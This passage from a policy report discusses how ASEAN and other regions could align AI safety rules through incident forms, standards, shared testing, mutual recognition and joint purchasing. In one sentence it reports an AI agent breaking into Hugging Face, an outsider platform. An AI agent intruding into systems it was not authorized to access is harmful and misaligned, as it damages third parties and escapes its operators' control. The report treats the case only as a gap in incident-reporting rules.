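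Evidence from enforcement will take even longer, since Vietnam's main deadlines fall in 2027. The final texts of Thailand's and Malaysia's AI laws will be a better early test. It would be evidence of regional influence if they included ASEAN's three arrangements for human involvement, or a definition of an AI incident that members had agreed on through the Safety Network. Risk classes and conformity assessments would not be evidence of it, because they could have come from the EU Act or Vietnam's law.

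## Which mechanisms could align AI safety requirements

Most governments in the three regions have not yet written an AI law, so regional bodies can still influence the drafts. A voluntary text can align some AI safety requirements more than others, because governments find some much easier to agree on.

### What a voluntary text can settle

Some parts of a safety requirement become more useful as more countries adopt them. If Malaysia and Thailand define a serious AI incident the same way, a company can send both the same report, and the two authorities can compare their cases. A non-binding guide may be enough here, as in the game about reporting formats. Other parts cost money or delay a product. A country that requires three months of testing before release, or makes developers pay for any harm, may fear that investment will go to a neighbor with lighter rules, and a voluntary promise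 doesn't remove that fear.

Most duties contain both parts:

| Requirement | Countries gain by sharing | Countries may want to weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Definition of an incident, report form | Deadline, fines for not reporting |
| Testing | Layout of the test file, choice of tests | Amount of testing, pass mark |
| Documentation | Template | What the supplier must disclose |
| Limits on release | Names of the risk levels | Delays, bans and recalls |
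| Liability | Meaning of "provider" and "user" | Who pays, and how much |

A guide can align the items in the middle column if officials agree on the drafting. Aligning those in the right-hand column usually takes a reward, a penalty or a buyer who can insist on it.

Some burdensome rules give countries little reason to undercut each other. If Vietnam requires hospitals to test software on Vietnamese patients' records, those patients get most of the benefit, so Vietnam has reason to require the test whatever Malaysia does. By contrast, testing a general-purpose model for its ability to help with cyberattacks benefits people worldwide, but the government that requires the test has to contend with the developer's opposition.

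### How AI differs from personal data

The strongest AI models come from a few firms, most of them American or Chinese. A data protection authority can start by enforcing its rules on domestic banks and shops, but an AI regulator in Ghana or Peru may need the cooperation of a developer that has no office in the country. If only one country demands a special test, the developer can refuse or delay releasing its product there. Such a country has more to fear from the developer ignoring both it and its neighbor than from the neighbor setting looser rules.

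Having so few developers also helps. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that they will favor some harmonization between governments' testing institutes, because they don't want to arrange access in many different ways or go through several evaluations that produce the same evidence.

Models also change within months, so a test report from January may describe a model that the company has replaced by June. The company's privacy practices will probably have changed little over the same period.

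Few people know how to test advanced models. The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 in its AI safety team (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A safety team of that size in each of ASEAN's eleven members would require 418 specialists.

Governments also have no settled AI counterpart to an adequacy decision. The closest is a rule in the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 39* page. It lets a testing body in a country that has an agreement with the EU do the work of the EU's own approved assessors, if the body meets the Act's requirements. Under such an agreement, a laboratory in São Paulo could assess a Brazilian system for sale in Europe. This would give Brazil less reason to copy the Act than an adequacy decision would, because the EU would be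 accepting the laboratory rather than Brazil's AI law.

### Common terms and incident forms

The easiest step for a regional body is to agree on what counts as an AI incident and what a report should contain, such as the model and its version, the harm, and what the company did about it. Each state can then write the definition into its law and publish the reporting form on its website.

ASEAN has already set common safety requirements for medical devices through a treaty, the Medical Device Directive, which all ten members of the time signed in 2014 (ASEAN, 2015). It defines an "adverse event" as a malfunction, deterioration or user error that caused, or could have caused, death or injury. An annex sets common requirements for alerts about devices already in use. The directive also covers software, so many hospital AI systems fall under it.

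For AI in general, ASEAN has only suggested that members develop a common understanding of incidents. Vietnam already has its own law, under which reports of serious incidents go to a single government portal, according to LuatVietnam's summary, *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025*. If ASEAN agreed on a reporting form before Thailand and Malaysia pass their laws, all three countries could easily use it. If ASEAN waits, Vietnam's form may become the regional one by default, which would be acceptable as long as it suits the other members.

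However, a common form doesn't make companies report incidents, and the definition of a faulty device doesn't fit every AI incident. In July 2026, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face was an outsider, not a customer using a faulty product. An AI form would need to cover harm to outsiders and specify which country's authority receives the report when the developer, the agent's operator and the victim are in different countries.

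### Technical standards cited in law

A statute can state a general duty, such as making a system reliable, and accept compliance with a named technical standard as proof. Engineers can then update the standard without a new act of parliament. Under ASEAN's device directive, for example, regulators presume that a device meets the relevant safety principles if it conforms to a recognized standard.

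*Position* (2026), a paper that calls for shared technical protocols for AI, argues that laws are needed to set thresholds and give authorities power, but can't ensure consistent practice across countries. It notes that ASEAN's AI guidance has no enforceable technical requirements. It also recommends that the new protocols be open and cheap to implement. Cost matters in the three regions because small companies there already find international privacy certificates too expensive.

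A weakness of relying on standards is that many of the AI standards don't exist yet. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU postponed its high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Kashyap attributes the delay to unfinished standards. A country that cites a standard in its law also depends on whoever writes the standard, and a small ministry can rarely afford to send experts to years of committee meetings.

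### A model law with drafting help

None of the regional AI texts so far is a model law, meaning a complete statute that countries can adapt. A regional body could write one and send lawyers to help ministries adapt it. The record on data protection and cybercrime suggests that the lawyers' help matters at least as much as the statute's text.

The main problem is delay. Some countries that HIPSSA helped took eight or nine years to pass a data protection law. An AI bill that took as long would regulate products no longer on the market. Drafters can reduce this risk by putting definitions, powers and rights of appeal in the statute and leaving tests and lists of high-risk uses to regulations. Vietnam did roughly this and issued both its decree and its list of high-risk systems within seven months of passing the law.

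### Shared testing

Countries that can't afford a full testing team could share one, or at least run the same tests and exchange results. Medical regulators already share inspections. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, one audit of a manufacturer can replace separate inspections by the authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. Singapore's Health Sciences Authority planned to apply for full membership in the second half of 2026 (HSA, 2026).

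The main network for AI safety is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments founded in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Of the 86 countries in ASEAN, the African Union and Latin America, only Kenya and Singapore are members.

The network has run several joint tests. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes one, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. This work is also useful outside the network, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Swahili or Vietnamese. The department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes another exercise, which tested AI agents for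 leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks.

In July 2026 the network, whose new acronym is NAAIMES, published its first shared guidance, *Best Practice* (2026). It covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another AI model, grades a model's answers. Under this guidance, evaluators first define what they want to measure and choose suitable tests. They avoid tests on which the best models all score too high to be distinguished. They then try different prompts and settings, because a badly chosen prompt can make a model look less capable than it is.

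The guidance leaves out AI agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a given way. It also leaves out how to interpret results, which regulators most need to know because they have to decide whether a score is good enough. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that members will next give particular attention to agents.

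The network's aims have also narrowed. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) lists mutual recognition of national risk assessments among the network's original purposes. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from its name and refocused on the science of measurement, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Comparable measurements would be a first step toward mutual recognition, so the change may only delay it. But the network isn't neutral, as NIST (2026), the US standards agency, wrote that the American institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there.

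Countries outside the network may also be unable to check test results. Canada's institute recommends that evaluators share as much as possible but withhold details that could help people make weapons or break into computers. A ministry in Laos may therefore learn that a model passed a test, but not how. ASEAN's own AI Safety Network could eventually give smaller members a shared team with access to such details. However, the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) doesn't list testing models among that network's tasks.

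### Accepting another country's evaluation

Mutual recognition saves more work than shared methods because a second authority accepts the first one's result. Singapore and Malaysia have come close to this for medical devices. Under their program, a device registered in Singapore gets a Malaysian review of 30 working days instead of 60, followed by up to 30 more for registration. In the other direction, Singapore shortens its review by up to 30 percent, according to HSA's *Regulatory Reliance*. Malaysia approved at least 15 products this way between September 2025 and March 2026, when the program moved from a pilot to full operation.

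The regulators call this *reliance* because each uses the other's work but still makes its own decision. According to Emergo by UL's *Malaysia MDA and Thai FDA Announce Pilot Regulatory Reliance Program*, Malaysia has also announced a pilot with Thailand, which a Thai official called a "sandbox" for the rest of ASEAN. Together, the arrangements cover two of ASEAN's 55 country pairs.

In principle, the EU AI Act already favors recognizing foreign assessments. The European Commission's *Recital 127* page ties this recognition to world trade rules and, like Article 39, makes it depend on an agreement with the other country. Vietnam's law has a domestic version that lets results from a supervised trial count toward the assessment of a high-risk system, as Rajah & Tann Asia notes. Vietnam could extend this to trials supervised by another ASEAN country's authority, but it would need a new rule.

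Recognition works only if countries agree on what they are recognizing. The program between Singapore and Malaysia excludes medical devices that the two countries put in different risk classes. AI laws are likely to cause such mismatches often, since governments are writing their own lists of high-risk uses. After an AI system is updated, the second country may also be relying on a test of a version that hospitals no longer use.

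### A hospital system in three countries

Suppose a Singaporean company builds software that uses emergency patients' notes to rank the patients by urgency. The company tests it in a Singapore hospital and wants to sell it in Malaysia and Vietnam. Each country wants evidence on four points: whether the software is technically sound, how it performs on local patients, whether the file is complete, and whether the authority's own experts agree with the conclusions. The table shows invented numbers of working days for a case where every country asks for evidence on all four points.

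| Task | Guidance alone | Common test file | Mutual recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| General technical tests, 60 days | 3 times | Once | Once |
| Writing the file, 10 days | 3 times | Once | Once |
| Tests on local patients, 20 days | 3 times | 3 times | 3 times |
| Full review by an authority, 30 days | 3 times | 3 times | Once |
| Short check of the first approval, 5 days | – | – | Twice |
| **Total** | **360 days** | **220 days** | **170 days** |

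Guidance alone doesn't determine what each country requires. All three governments may endorse ASEAN's principle of safety while each authority asks for different tests in a different format, so the company has to do the work three times. Or a country without specific rules might ask for almost nothing, which would be cheaper for the company but riskier for patients.

With a common test file, the three authorities agree on the general tests and on how the company should present them, but each still reviews the file and makes its own decision. ASEAN's device directive has such a file, the Common Submission Dossier Template, but a company still has to apply for approval in each country (JETRO, *ASEAN 医療機器指令の概要と各国の対応状況向調査*, 2022). A test file for AI would need more detail on the model's version, the languages tested and the patients whose records the testers used.

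Even a shared form layout helps little if companies use different tests. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which discusses reusable templates for arguing that an AI system is safe, warns that evidence from unstandardized tests is hard to verify or reproduce. Malaysia could receive a fully completed form from one company and still be unable to compare the results with another's.

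With mutual recognition, Malaysia and Vietnam accept Singapore's technical review after a short check. In this example, the common file saves 140 days and recognition saves only 50 more. If a full review took 90 days instead of 30, the file would still save 140 days, but recognition would save another 170. Recognition is therefore most valuable where authorities are slow or short of experts, but those authorities are also the least able to check whether they should trust a foreign approval.

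It would be a mistake for Malaysia and Vietnam to drop their local tests, even though this could save the company another 40 days. A model that works well on English notes in Singapore may misread abbreviations in a Hanoi hospital. Kashyap argues that hospitals should run their own tests as well as obtain the supplier's test results, because those results usually come from Europe or the United States.

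Vietnam's list of high-risk AI leaves out software that helps diagnose patients, so this product might need no AI conformity assessment there. If Singapore or Malaysia treated it as high-risk, they would have no equivalent Vietnamese assessment to recognize under their AI rules, and the countries would have to rely on device law instead.

If the software later ranks a patient too low and the patient dies, recognition of the test doesn't determine whether the company, the hospital or an authority should pay. Each country would still apply its own liability law unless the agreement also covered liability.

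### Joint purchasing and published reviews

Public buyers can impose conditions without a new AI law. A group of health ministries could agree to buy only from suppliers that share their test results, give notice before updating a model, report incidents by a deadline, cooperate with inspections and let a hospital suspend the system. Kashyap recommends similar terms for individual contracts. Joint terms would be harder for a developer to refuse, because it would lose several national health systems as customers instead of one.

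Countries could align AI safety requirements by buying AI jointly under common safety conditions. The Pan American Health Organization has bought vaccines jointly for countries in Latin America and the Caribbean since the late 1970s. AI is harder to buy this way because hospitals need systems that fit their own records and languages. Joint terms would also not cover private hospitals, and a large country might buy separately if it could get a lower price. No regional body in Southeast Asia, Africa or Latin America appears to buy AI under common safety conditions yet.

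Peer review would assess governments rather than companies. Experts from other countries would check each state's AI law and how its regulator applies it, then publish their findings. The Financial Action Task Force is the strongest precedent, but its reviews matter because banks react to them.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) already compares states' AI governance from outside. To reach its top tier on AI agents, a state needs rules for agents, limits on what they may do, human oversight, records that make their actions traceable, and evidence that its regulator has acted. The comparison also covers cross-border work, including joint investigations and decisions about foreign providers. These criteria are better than a count of statutes because they cover what states do as well as what their laws say. But investors, lenders and other regulators wouldn't use an AI review's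 grades in their decisions at first, and until they did, a low grade would do a country little harm.

A regional body could start by reviewing only members that apply for mutual recognition. A bad review would then have a definite consequence, because the member's neighbors would keep requiring their own tests.

### Agreements that ready states join first

ASEAN's digital economy agreement will let willing members act before the others. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada expects the agreement to develop through future protocols and implementing arrangements. The agreement's section on emerging technologies covers AI, and a protocol on incident reports or test files could begin with Singapore, Malaysia and Vietnam.

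The device directive suggests that formal membership may be a poor guide to which countries are ready. The NUS Centre for International Law's *2014 ASEAN Medical Device Directive* page lists formal acceptances by Singapore and Laos in 2015 and by other countries later, most recently the Philippines in 2021. As of January 2024, it listed none for Thailand or Brunei. Yet in March 2022 JETRO counted Thailand, along with Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, as a country whose device rules already followed the directive. Vietnam and the Philippines had accepted it but were still changing some of their rules. An AI protocol should therefore admit countries based on what their authorities do as well as what their governments have ratified.

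The Council of Europe's AI convention is the most advanced treaty of this kind. It opened for signature in September 2024, including to countries outside Europe. Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* that it needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 20 states and the EU had signed by late October 2026, but only the EU had ratified (on 15 May 2026). The convention was therefore not yet in force. Uruguay is the only signatory from the three regions.

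The AI convention also lets each party choose whether to apply its principles to private firms or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will carry out its obligations through the AI Act, which it had already passed, so ratification required little new law. What a government would gain from joining, beyond showing support for the convention's principles, is less clear than with the Budapest Convention.

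### Conditions for access to a large market

The EU can require safety measures from developers that smaller countries couldn't compel. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models against any company that offers one in the EU, wherever the company has its headquarters, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes how the powers escalate:

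1. The AI Office demands documents and other information.
2. If these aren't enough, or if independent experts warn of a serious risk, it can evaluate the model, including through access to the source code.
3. It can order the company to reduce a risk or, in the most serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The European Commission can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It describes technical talks with companies as its "first tool of choice". Within weeks, it made its first formal move by sending information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

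Other countries may benefit from European requirements without doing anything. If a company retrains a model to remove a dangerous ability, users in Nairobi probably get the safer version too, because training a separate model for Europe would be expensive. But a company can cheaply apply a filter or a usage limit only to European users. It could also keep a model out of Europe and sell it elsewhere. Bradford's condition that companies can't easily treat Europe separately therefore holds for only some safety measures.

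The EU's own capacity is limited. Soares reports that in July 2026 the AI Office had 34 people in its compliance team and 38 in its safety team, and that the Commission had proposed 38 more posts. The EU also faces political pressure. After the Commission announced a fine against Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". A smaller group of countries that tried to impose similar conditions would have less money, fewer experts and more to lose from American retaliation.

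Smaller countries can still use the EU's work. Developers already prepare documents for the Commission or under its voluntary code of practice, which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed but Meta has not. Under a regional agreement, authorities could ask a developer for the parts of those documents that it can safely share, which would take the company little extra work. Christoph expects regulators elsewhere to build on the EU's information if it is useful and portable. The regional authorities would still need at least a few people who could read it critically, and would have no say in which risks the EU asks about.

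### The case against harmonizing early

Early harmonization may lock in poor rules. The international network has no shared guidance on testing AI agents yet, and the EU has postponed its own high-risk rules. If eleven countries adopted the same pass mark in 2027, they could all be wrong, and none would have tried an alternative. Changing the rules might also be slow. Under ASEAN's device directive, the committee can revise its list of recognized standards only by consensus, so one government can block an improvement.

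Supporters of early harmonization can reply that waiting also fixes rules in place, but separately in each country. Once Thailand and Malaysia have their own definitions, portals and registered testing bodies, officials and companies will have reasons to defend them. ASEAN's negotiators found it harder to agree on personal data than on AI, partly because members already had data laws. Governments can agree on the form of the evidence without agreeing on the pass mark. All eleven members could use the same test file while Singapore requires a higher score than Laos, and comparing the files would show sooner whether the stricter rule made any difference.

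The reply is convincing for definitions, incident forms and test files, as long as they have a revision date and can be changed without unanimity. It is much weaker for pass marks and release limits, where good tests are still missing. If a model looks dangerous, countries may need limits before good tests exist, but those limits should be easy to change and need not match across countries.

Even a test file can mislead regulators. According to the network's guidance, automated grading draws evaluators toward whatever a machine can score easily. A form with twenty boxes for test scores would likewise draw regulators toward what is easy to score, so companies should also have to state on the form what they didn't test and why.
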